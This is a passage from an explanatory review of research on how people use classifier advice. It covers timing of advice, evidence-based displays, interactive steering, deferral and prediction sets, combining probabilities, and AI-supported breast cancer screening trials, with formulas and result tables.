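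Across all findings, radiologists were 91% accurate when they saw the advice at once and 90% accurate when they answered first, while the AI alone was 94% accurate. These figures are misleadingly high because only about 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time. The rate of missed findings is more informative. It was 16% when radiologists saw the advice at once, 17% when they answered first and 18% for the AI alone. The timing of the advice changed how much the radiologists agreed with the AI but had little effect on how well they did.

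### Evidence without a recommendation

Under all these rules, the person still decides whether to accept the AI's answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which need not give an answer. The person chooses a hypothesis, and the AI shows the evidence for and against it. The AI may also filter out unlikely hypotheses or suggest new ones, but the person decides which to explore.

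*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, which it calls "recommend and defend". For a patch of skin, the software might list melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, with the evidence for and against each, instead of naming one diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer. Bansal and colleagues had already tried giving the case for the AI's top two answers. This didn't improve accuracy, but their display still indicated which answer the AI preferred.

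Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, carried out a controlled test. Their software measures evidence with a quantity called the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x*, it is

ln[*P*(*x* given *h*) / *P*(*x* given not *h*)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose the three price groups are the same size, and 60% of high-priced houses, 30% of medium-priced houses and 10% of low-priced houses are less than ten years old. Then 20% of the houses that are not high-priced are less than ten years old, so for a house of that age the weight for "high" is ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.1. The same calculation gives −0.2 for "medium" and −1.5 for "low". If the features are independent given the price group, adding the weights for age, location and so on gives the total evidence for each price group.

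Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as location and quality of construction. A model predicted the price correctly for 6 of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction, so they didn't know which price the evidence was for. The third group saw the evidence for all three prices and no prediction.

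| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Did not choose the model's answer when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave that their answer was right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. People who saw the evidence for all three prices had the best scores by a small margin and took no longer than the others.

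Simply hiding the prediction worked less well. It reduced agreement with the model's errors by almost as much, but people also ignored much of the model's good evidence. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often relied on their own knowledge of houses instead, apparently because they couldn't tell what the evidence was for. Those who saw evidence for all three prices used it more often, and some noticed when two prices had similar support.

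Evidence can mislead people as much as a recommendation can. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the true answer was high. Hiding the prediction doesn't end reliance on the model, because the evidence weights come from the same model. Nobody judged the houses without help, so the experiment can't show how many of the remaining errors people would have made anyway.

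### Steering the classifier

Another group of designs lets people act on the classifier and see how it responds. For example, if a bird-identification model seems to be relying on a branch, the user could direct it to the beak. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look ...*, using a model that divides a photograph into a grid of 49 patches, matches these with patches in similar training photographs and predicts the species from the matches.

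Everyone in the experiment saw the model's prediction and five training photographs of the predicted species, with the matching patches marked, and then accepted or rejected the prediction. In the interactive version, users could first select the patches the model should use and see its new prediction and explanation, as many times as they liked. In one example, the model used only the bird's body and predicted a summer tanager. When the user added the beak, the model correctly predicted a cardinal.

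The 18 participants, whom Nguyen and colleagues call experts, had expertise in machine learning, not birds. They made 1,400 decisions. The model was right on half of the photographs, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| | Fixed explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| AI right | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| AI wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |

Interactivity made no significant difference, even though people steered the model about twice per photograph. They still accepted about 40% of its errors.

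How people reacted to the new predictions helps to explain this. If the model kept its original answer after they steered it, they accepted that answer 91% of the time when it was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. If the model changed its answer, they accepted the original less often, at 75% when it was right and 35–38% when it was wrong. People seem to have taken a stable answer as a sign that the model was right, which also made them more willing to accept wrong answers that didn't change.

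Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Most of the birds were large and well centred in the photographs, so the model was usually already using the right part of the image. The model also had weaknesses that no choice of patches could fix. Steering might therefore help more in cluttered scenes or with a better model. A third reason could be that the participants knew little about birds. Someone who doesn't know which features distinguish a cardinal from a summer tanager can't easily tell whether the model should use the beak.

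Helping an AI make its prediction can also make people more likely to agree with it. In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023) gave novices photographs of uncommon birds that they were unlikely to recognise. Some asked the AI for a suggestion, while others described features of the bird to guide its prediction. Those who described features agreed with the AI more and thought better of it as a teammate. This might help when people would otherwise ignore an accurate AI, but greater agreement doesn't show that they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

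People also don't want every kind of control. In Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), *Interactivity x Explainability*, 24 people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning tried three interactive features on mock-up explanations. A slider hid the less important parts of an explanation, labels appeared when the user pointed at part of the bird, and menus let the user alter features such as wing colour to see how the prediction would change. Participants preferred the labels to both a fixed explanation and the menus. Half of them found the menus overwhelming, since six menus with two options each gave 64 possible birds. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one feature at a time and then changed it back. Six participants cleared up a misunderstanding of the explanation this way. Panigrahi and colleagues measured preferences and understanding but did not test whether people caught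 more of a model's errors.

### Correcting the model's concepts

Some classifiers are easier to correct because they work in two steps. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates whether an image shows named features, such as a scaly patch of skin, and then predicts the label from those estimates. If the model has missed the scales, a user can move a slider to mark them as present, and the model predicts the label again.

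The researchers who introduced these models showed that predictions improved when software replaced wrong estimates with the true values. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could achieve the same improvement. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged 10 images of either melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. The model was right on 7 of the 10.

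Seven of the twelve doctors used the sliders, and only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's label. The changes mostly made the model's list of features more accurate, but not its labels. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted features differently from people. Also unlike in the automatic test, people changed only two or three of the model's 22 concepts on an average image. Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

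Doctors agreed with the model's first label on 66% of the images where they used the sliders and on 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues see this as a sign of better-calibrated trust, because 66% is close to the model's 70% accuracy. But the doctors may have used the sliders mainly on images where they already disagreed with the model. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also doesn't show whether people agreed with the model on the images it labelled correctly.

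In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards from an image. This time, using the sliders was associated with more agreement with the model rather than less, but again accuracy did not improve significantly. Just showing the concepts did help. With the better of two models, players chose the best move 91.0% of the time when they could see how it had read the cards and 84.6% of the time when they saw only its advice. With the weaker model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Seeing the concepts probably helped because players can easily check whether the model has added up the cards correctly, whereas few features of a skin lesion are that easy to check.

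### Telling people where the classifier is weak

People can also learn where a classifier tends to fail, either during onboarding (the training they receive before they start to use a system) or from a description of the AI's strengths and weaknesses shown beside each case. Chen, Feng and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect this to help, since information about where the classifier fails draws on the correct labels.

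Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, built such descriptions automatically. Their AI was right 80% of the time when predicting whether someone in California earned more than $80,000 a year. They trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first would be wrong. A decision tree sorts people into groups by checking one attribute after another, such as age or job. For each new case, the display could show how often the AI was right about people in the same group.

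The 272 participants did 10 practice cases and 40 that counted, and learned after each one whether they had been right. Some worked alone, and the others received different amounts of information about the AI:

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after learning that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
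| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Both were also slightly more accurate than the AI, so on average they achieved complementarity. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy before they started, about the simplest form of onboarding, added little. That figure is the same for every case, so, like the uninformative confidence score described earlier, it can't help people decide which predictions to reject.

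The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these 8 so that the confidence or group accuracy shown was appropriately low (below 80%) for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw either number were less likely to follow the AI's errors when the number was low and more likely to follow them when it was high.

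Group accuracy did about as well as the confidence score. Behzad and colleagues suggest that it gave people slightly better-calibrated trust, but the two groups of participants did not differ significantly on the AI's errors. The decision tree was only 66% accurate at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones on data with equal numbers of each, so a tool that found weaknesses more reliably might do better. Participants saw only a number, without the reason for it, so the experiment did not test whether a description in words, such as "often wrong about self-employed people", would teach them more.

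### The price of rejecting more errors

The table compares four of these designs with simpler versions of the same task. It shows how often people ended up with the AI's answer when it was wrong, and how often they failed to reach the correct answer when the AI was right.

| Source | Change in design | Followed wrong advice | Missed right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | From advice at once to cognitive forcing | 64% to 48% | About 28% to 33% |
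| Fogliato and colleagues | From advice at once to answering first | 38% to 34% | 4% to 6% |
| Le and colleagues | From a prediction to evidence for every option | 74% to 53% | 18% to 24% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | From a fixed to an interactive explanation | 40% to 41% | 15% to 13% |

The percentages include cases where people would have given the same answer without the AI, so they are not pure measures of over-reliance and under-reliance. The first row's figure for missed right advice is an estimate from the averages given earlier, and the radiologists' figures cover only findings on which experts usually agree. Still, all three designs that reduced agreement with wrong advice also seem to have made people miss more right advice.

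Showing people evidence for every option made them about 21 points less likely to agree with wrong advice, but about 7 points more likely to miss right advice. Whether that is worth it depends on how often the AI is wrong. In an experiment where it is wrong half the time, people would accept about 10 fewer errors per 100 cases and miss about 3 more right answers. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would accept only 2 fewer errors and miss 6 more right answers. The two effects balance when the AI is right about 76% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably adjust to a better AI. But many classifiers in use are more accurate than that, so experiments that include many errors may make these designs look more useful than they would be in practice.

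Showing people how reliable the AI is on each case came closest to reducing both overreliance and underreliance. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, it led people to follow more of the AI's right answers and fewer of the errors that came with a warning, but they also followed more of the errors that came without a warning.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest limiting the burden of forcing by using it only on the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For example, a radiologist might see most of the AI's assessments immediately but have to answer first when the AI's confidence is low. This would save effort and avoid interfering with most good advice, but it would not catch errors the AI makes with high confidence.

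## From 2018: dividing cases between the person and the classifier

In almost all the designs described so far, a person decides every case and the classifier only advises. The alternative is to divide the cases, so that the classifier decides some alone and passes the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral. Deferral spares people from judging each piece of advice, but someone has to work out in advance which cases to leave to the classifier.

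### A confidence threshold

The simplest deferral rule uses *p*, the classifier's confidence in its top label. If *p* reaches a certain threshold, the classifier decides, and otherwise a person does. To find the best threshold, suppose the person is right with probability *h*, an error costs *m*, and the person's time costs *c* per case. If the confidence is calibrated, leaving a case to the classifier costs *m*(1 − *p*) on average, and passing it on costs *m*(1 − *h*) + *c*. The classifier should therefore decide whenever

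*p* ≥ *h* − *c*/*m*.

If the person is right 80% of the time, a reading costs $10 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 0.7. If an error costs $1,000 instead, the threshold rises to 0.79.

A threshold works well for the classifier described earlier, which shows 96% confidence on half of its cases and 64% on the other half. If someone who is right 70% of the time takes only the 64% cases, the two get 83 of 100 right. They would get the same result if the person read every case and made perfect use of the confidence score as advice, but the person would then read twice as many cases. As before, this works only if confidence is lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

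The rule also assumes the person is equally accurate on every case. In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, people were less accurate than the AI even on the cases where its confidence was lowest, so passing those cases to them would have reduced accuracy.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) addressed this in *Predict Responsibly* by training the classifier and the deferral rule together. Their method needs the correct label for each training case and also the answer a person gave. If *s* is the probability that the system defers, training minimises the sum over all cases of

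(1 − *s*) × (classifier's loss) + *s* × (person's loss + γ),

where a loss measures how wrong an answer is and γ is a charge for the person's time. The system can then learn to keep a case it is unsure about if the person would probably do worse.

A made-up set of 100 cases shows the difference:

| Type of case | Cases | Classifier right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 38 | 34 |
| Hard for the classifier only | 40 | 28 | 36 |
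| Hard for both | 20 | 12 | 10 |

The classifier alone gets 78 cases right, and the person alone gets 80. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the classifier keeps only the easy cases and the person handles the rest, for a total of 38 + 36 + 10 = 84 right. A system that has learned where the person does well also keeps the 20 cases that are hard for both, and the total rises to 86.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more label. The network gives each ordinary label *y* a probability *q*(*y*) and gives deferral a probability *q*(defer), and these add up to 1. The loss on a training case is

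−log *q*(correct label) − *r* log *q*(defer),

where *r* is 1 if the person answered that case correctly and 0 if not. Each correct answer from the person therefore pushes the network towards deferring on similar cases.

Suppose that among cases that look alike to the network, label *y* is correct with probability *P*(*y*) and the person is right with probability *h*. The average loss is smallest when *q*(*y*) = *P*(*y*)/(1 + *h*) and *q*(defer) = *h*/(1 + *h*). Since the denominators are the same, "defer" gets the highest output exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the best label is. For example, if the best label has a 70% chance of being correct and the person is right 85% of the time, the outputs are 0.38 for that label and 0.46 for "defer", so the system passes the case to the person.

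Such a rule is only as good as its record of the person's answers. To build that record, a hospital would need radiologists to read thousands of cases without help, and a rule trained on one radiologist's strengths may not suit a colleague.

### Choosing from a short list

A classifier can also narrow the options to a short list, called a *prediction set*, and let the person choose from it. Conformal prediction builds these sets with a guarantee about how often they contain the correct label.

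Suppose the developers of a bird-identification app want the correct species on the list at least 90% of the time. They take 99 labelled photographs that they did not use in training and score each one as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct species. They then find the 90th smallest score, say 0.85. For a new photograph, the list contains every species with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%.

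In general, with *m* labelled cases and an acceptable failure rate α, the set for a case *x* is

*S*(*x*) = {*y* : *s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q*},

where *s* is the score and *q* is the ⌈(*m* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score among the labelled cases (the brackets mean rounding up). The set contains the correct label with a probability between 1 − α and about 1 − α + 1/(*m* + 1), or 90% to 91% in the example. This holds even for a poor classifier, which simply produces longer lists. But the new photographs must resemble the 99 labelled ones, and the guarantee is an average. The list could contain the right species for 99% of ducks and only 60% of warblers.

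De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, study a version in which the person must choose from the list. They cite a large experiment by Straitouri and colleagues in which people did worse when they were free to choose other labels. People rarely found the right answer when the list lacked it, and more often got the answer wrong when the list contained it. With a compulsory list, people don't have to decide when to trust it, but they are certain to be wrong whenever the right label is missing. When there are only two possible labels, this is a form of deferral, because a list of one label decides the case and a list of both leaves it to the person.

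Conformal prediction doesn't always produce the most useful list. De Toni and colleagues give an example, recast here with diseases as the labels. A patient has a 40% chance of having disease A, a 35% chance of B and a 25% chance of C. The doctor can't recognise A, so when the patient has it, she picks at random from the list. When the patient has B or C, she recognises it 60% of the time and otherwise mistakes it for A, but she never confuses B with C.

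| List | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A, B | 41% |
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, C | 60% |

The best list leaves out A, the most likely disease. The doctor then misdiagnoses every patient who has A but correctly diagnoses everyone who has B or C. Conformal prediction can't produce this list, because it adds labels in order of probability. A clinic might not want the list anyway, since A might be the most harmful disease to miss.

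A computer could find the best list by trying them all, but 50 labels allow more than a quadrillion lists. De Toni and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly. They start from another hard problem, finding out whether a social network contains *k* people who all know one another. They turn each of the *n* people in the network into a label, make all the labels equally likely, and suppose that an expert may confuse two labels only if those two people don't know each other. Some list then gives the expert an accuracy of at least *k*/*n* exactly when the network contains such a group, so a fast way to find the best list would also solve the network problem quickly. Even guaranteeing a list that comes reasonably close to the best is NP-hard.

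They therefore propose a greedy method, which builds a list one label at a time. It estimates the accuracy of a list *S* as

Σ *f*(*y*) × *C*(*y*, *y*) / Σ *C*(*y*′, *y*),

where both sums run over the labels in *S*, *f*(*y*) is the classifier's probability for *y*, and *C*(*y*′, *y*) is how often the expert, working alone, answers *y*′ when the truth is *y*. The method first considers only the most likely label, then the top two, then the top three and so on. Each time it starts with an empty list, keeps adding whichever label helps the estimate most until it runs out, and remembers the best list it has seen. Its estimate is never worse than that of conformal prediction, because each round ends with a list that conformal prediction could have produced.

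In simulations based on synthetic and real expert predictions, the greedy method found nearly optimal lists and did better than conformal prediction. It would still fail on the example above, because the estimate for a list of one label is that label's probability. The method therefore always starts with the most likely disease and can never reach the list of B and C.

### Combining two probabilities

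Software can also take a judgement from the person and another from the classifier, then combine them. Steyvers, Tejeda, Kerrigan and Smyth (2022) used this approach to classify images in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. Combining a person with a classifier worked better than combining people with people or classifiers with classifiers.

In the simplest case there are two labels, equally common beforehand, and the person and the classifier are *conditionally independent*. This means that once the true label is known, one party's evidence says nothing about the other's. The odds then multiply. Suppose the classifier gives a 0.7 probability that a review is fake and the person gives 0.2:

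(0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58.

Odds of 0.58 correspond to a probability of 0.58/1.58, or about 0.37. The review is probably genuine, because the person's confidence that it is genuine is higher than the classifier's confidence that it is fake.

If one label is more common than the other, both probabilities already take this into account. Multiplying their odds counts it twice, so the formula has to divide by the prior odds once. Suppose only 10% of reviews are fake, which gives prior odds of 1/9. The combined odds become 0.58 × 9 ≈ 5.25, and the probability rises to 0.84. It rises because the person's 0.2 is twice the 10% base rate, so the person and the classifier have both found evidence that the review is fake.

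### When both parties have seen the same evidence

Multiplying the odds goes wrong when the evidence overlaps. Suppose pneumonia has even prior odds, and a doctor and a classifier each put the probability at 80%. The formula gives 94%. This is reasonable if the doctor is going by the patient's cough and the classifier by the X-ray. If both are going by the same shadow on the X-ray, the second opinion adds nothing and the answer should stay at 80%.

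Kong and colleagues' model of correlation neglect, introduced earlier, gives the correction. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person and the AI are equally capable, each one's log-odds should be multiplied by a weight of 1/(1 + λ) before the two are added. When half of the evidence is shared, the weight is 2/3, and two opinions of 80% combine to 86%. In the example with 0.7 and 0.2, the answer changes from 0.37 to 0.41.

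People don't do this arithmetic consciously, but they may combine evidence as if none of it were shared. The model shows when an organisation should then withhold the AI's advice, show it, or let the AI decide alone. It measures each party's capability by a number τ, such that a party working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For people who ignore the overlap and give the AI's evidence full weight:

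- Withhold the advice if τ(AI)/τ(person) is below 2λ − 1.
- Let the AI decide alone if the ratio is above (1 + √(1 + 8λ))/(4λ).
- Show the advice if the ratio is between these limits.

For a person who is right 75% of the time alone, the limits correspond to these levels of AI accuracy:

| Evidence shared | Withhold advice | Show advice | Automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | Up to 85% | Above 85% |
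| 50% | Never | Up to 80% | Above 80% |
| 90% | Below 73% | 73–76% | Above 76% |

The more evidence the person and the AI share, the narrower the range in which advice is worth showing. Both limits of that range also depend on trust. If the person gives the AI's evidence only half weight, there is less double counting, so the limit for withholding advice at 90% overlap falls from 73% to 70%. But the person also gains less from a strong AI, so the limit for automation at 50% overlap falls from 80% to 79%. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse with the AI than either party alone, so withholding advice or automating helps only because people combine the evidence imperfectly.

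In the question-answering data, GPT-4o fell in the region for automation, since it was right 88.4% of the time alone and people using it were right 85.1% of the time. Llama was on the border, at 78.7% alone and 79.5% with people. Only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with evidence people already had, so double counting probably did little harm. The main loss came from the low weight people gave GPT-4o's answers. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed its answer 70% of the time, while the rule in the simulation mentioned earlier, which used only the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question, followed it 92% of the time. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than real people, probably because people could read Llama's reasoning and spot mistakes.

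These regions do not distinguish between questions within a set, so an AI that falls in the automation region on average may still need a person for some kinds of question. Kong and colleagues' estimates of overlap ranged from about 20% in mathematics to nearly zero in moral reasoning.

### Radiologists who did no better with advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used data from 227 professional radiologists to test dividing cases between radiologists and an AI. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, because most of these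 conditions have no definitive test.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make those answers more accurate on average. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, which suggests that they have useful information that the AI lacks.

The average concealed gains and losses that cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. A purely rational radiologist would never lose, on average, by getting more information, and one who merely gave the AI too little weight would still gain something. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for a different mistake. They fitted the equation

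radiologist's final log-odds = *b* × (AI's evidence) + *d* × (radiologist's own log-odds).

The best-fitting version had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88 and calculated the AI's evidence as if the radiologist had not seen the same X-ray. This means the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and also ignored its overlap with their own.

Ignoring the overlap can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, that prediction is evidence for the abnormality. But if the radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow, and the AI usually gives patients with such a shadow much more than 30%, then the prediction is evidence against it. The researchers estimated that 22.5% of the readings were of this kind, and on these the AI's predictions made radiologists less accurate.

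They then worked out who should decide each case. For every level of the AI's score, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI, and chose the option with the lowest total of

*m* × (expected loss from wrong decisions) + (cost of the radiologist's time).

Here *m* is the cost of a missed abnormality, and a reading costs $10. The expected loss also counts false alarms, at about half the cost of a miss. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists take more of the cases, up to 51%, and they should read most of these without seeing the AI's predictions. The most accurate division makes fewer errors than having a radiologist read every case, and saves $4.90 per case.

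This is a strong argument against showing advice on every case by default, but the division was only calculated from the experimental data. Radiologists who know that they get only the uncertain cases might read them differently, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. The AI was also an academic model published in 2019, and the calculation considered one abnormality at a time, whereas radiologists look for many at once. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would keep making the same mistakes. If they could learn to combine the evidence properly, the best division would give many more cases to radiologists with AI help. Their training for the experiment, which included 50 example cases, was evidently not enough.

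### Dividing the work in breast screening

Breast screening is well suited to dividing cases because nearly all examinations are normal and many European programmes have two radiologists read each one. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of five screening services, an AI alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. The AI would also have recalled more women (6.5% against 5.5%).

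A full deferral system would let the AI clear low-risk examinations by itself. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes such a proposal by Moshina and colleagues, who ran an AI on 30,724 past examinations from Norway. If radiologists had read only the examinations the AI rated high-risk, they would have had about 70% less to read, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it found at screening. Because the study was retrospective, it can't show how carefully radiologists would read if every examination they saw were rated high-risk.

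AI can also act as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the examination went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither reader had found anything. This design prevents the AI's result from influencing the first readings, but it adds work.

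The Swedish MASAI trial, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, used a more cautious division. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give the details. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, the AI first gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that each score covered about a tenth of examinations:

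| Risk score | Radiologists | What they saw from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Risk score |
| 8–9 | One | Risk score, then marks on suspicious regions |
| 10 | Two | Risk score, then marks on suspicious regions |

Radiologists read each examination first without the marks and then with them. The system also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could refer doubtful cases to a meeting of two radiologists. The AI thus determined how many people read each examination and advised them, but it never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

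Among the first 80,033 women, this cut the number of readings by 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women:

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
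| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not raise their number by more than 20%, and it succeeded. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

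ecancer also gives the counts behind the percentages. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, while 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. The higher detection rate therefore comes mostly from 76 extra cancers found at screening and only slightly from the 11 fewer that screening missed. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced only years later, or never have caused harm. But the improvement in detection held for invasive cancers, so harmless early growths are unlikely to explain all of it.

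The trial's good results do not necessarily contradict Agarwal and colleagues, even though nearly all its radiologists saw the AI's assessment. The trial compared mostly single reading with AI against double reading without it. It had no group in which the same AI sorted the examinations but radiologists didn't see its assessment, so the results can't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting, the scores, the marks or the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. They support the procedure as a whole, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, but leave open the effect of showing the advice.

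### Groups of doctors and models

Some researchers have combined more than one person and one classifier. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes how Nikolas Zöller and colleagues combined diagnoses from doctors and five language models on more than 2,100 written case descriptions. Groups of models alone outperformed 85% of the doctors. Mixed groups did better still, and adding even one model to a group of doctors, or one doctor to a group of models, improved the result.

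The gain came from doctors and models making different errors. Zöller and colleagues found that when the models failed, a doctor often knew the answer. If three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The vote is right only 80% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

The benefit was clearest on open-ended questions with many possible answers. This makes sense because wrong answers can be spread over many diagnoses, while right answers match. With only two labels, all wrong answers are the same, so agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

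These groups were simulations that combined answers people and models had already given separately, so nobody saw the AI's answer and had to decide whether to follow it. The results therefore show how much useful information people and models have between them. A doctor who reads a model's diagnosis before making their own may lose some of that information. The cases were also short texts with no patient to examine.

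### Letting users choose when to delegate

In the systems above, a designer or an algorithm divides the cases. Users can also divide them by deciding whether to hand over each task before they see the AI's answer. To do this well, they need to know how accurate both they and the AI are on that kind of task. Knowing their own accuracy also seems to help people use AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI.

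*AI, Take the Wheel* studied delegation in trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played with 16 AI systems. Trivia is harder than ordinary classification because it has no fixed list of answers. In one part of the game, a moderator read out clues that became gradually easier, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. After a wrong answer, the whole team was barred from that question and could lose 5 points. Between questions, players could silence an AI teammate for the rest of the game. They silenced one AI after it confidently answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ.

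The study recorded 387 of these decisions and estimated how many points each team would have scored if it had silenced its AI earlier, later or never. Eight of the nine teams did better than they would have with their AI always on, and the teams captured 79% of the largest possible gain. The exception was a strong team that silenced its AI too often. Players based these decisions mainly on the AI's recent accuracy, and silenced it more on topics where it tended to do poorly, such as music and spatial reasoning.

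Their timing was poor, though. Only 9% of decisions came at the best moment, 73% came too late, and the other 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. The standard is harsh, since it assumes perfect knowledge of how the AI will do on later questions. A team also has to let an AI make some mistakes before it can know that the AI is unreliable, which helps explain the late decisions. These players found out within moments whether each answer was right, whereas a radiologist who leaves a scan to an AI might not find out for two years, if ever, that it missed a cancer.

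Players also could not switch an AI off for only part of the game. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends finer controls, for example by topic, so a team could leave military history to the AI and keep music for itself. Such controls would divide questions between the team and the AI as a deferral algorithm does, but the user would set the rule.

### Who answers for automated cases

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist made the decision on every examination, including any in which a cancer was missed. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still has to read each case. Agarwal and colleagues point to legal and regulatory obstacles to full automation, and note that the AI tools approved in the United States for clinical decisions usually play a supporting role.

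Under the Norwegian proposal, the AI system alone would read most examinations. The people who choose the threshold would know in advance roughly how many cancers the system will miss. It seems unfair to blame a radiologist for errors on examinations they never saw. Responsibility would more naturally lie with the screening programme that set the threshold and the company that supplied the software, though how a court would divide it between them is a separate question. A compulsory short list raises a milder form of the same problem, because the doctor signs the diagnosis but the list may have left out the right one.

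Keeping a person on every case doesn't fully solve this. A radiologist who sees a risk score of 2 on hundreds of normal examinations in a row may start approving them with little thought, like the operators Bainbridge described, but would still be accountable for any mistake.

Automated cases are also harder to check, because the software's misses are discovered only if a cancer appears later. A programme that automates some of its readings could send radiologists a random sample of the cleared examinations, without telling them which ones the software had cleared. This would add slightly to the radiologists' work but give an early warning if the software began to fail.

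## From 2023: measuring whether reliance is appropriate

The earlier experiments measured reliance in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Some researchers asked people how much they trusted the AI, some counted how often people agreed with it, and others looked only at the accuracy of the final decisions. From 2023, several groups tried to settle what to measure instead.

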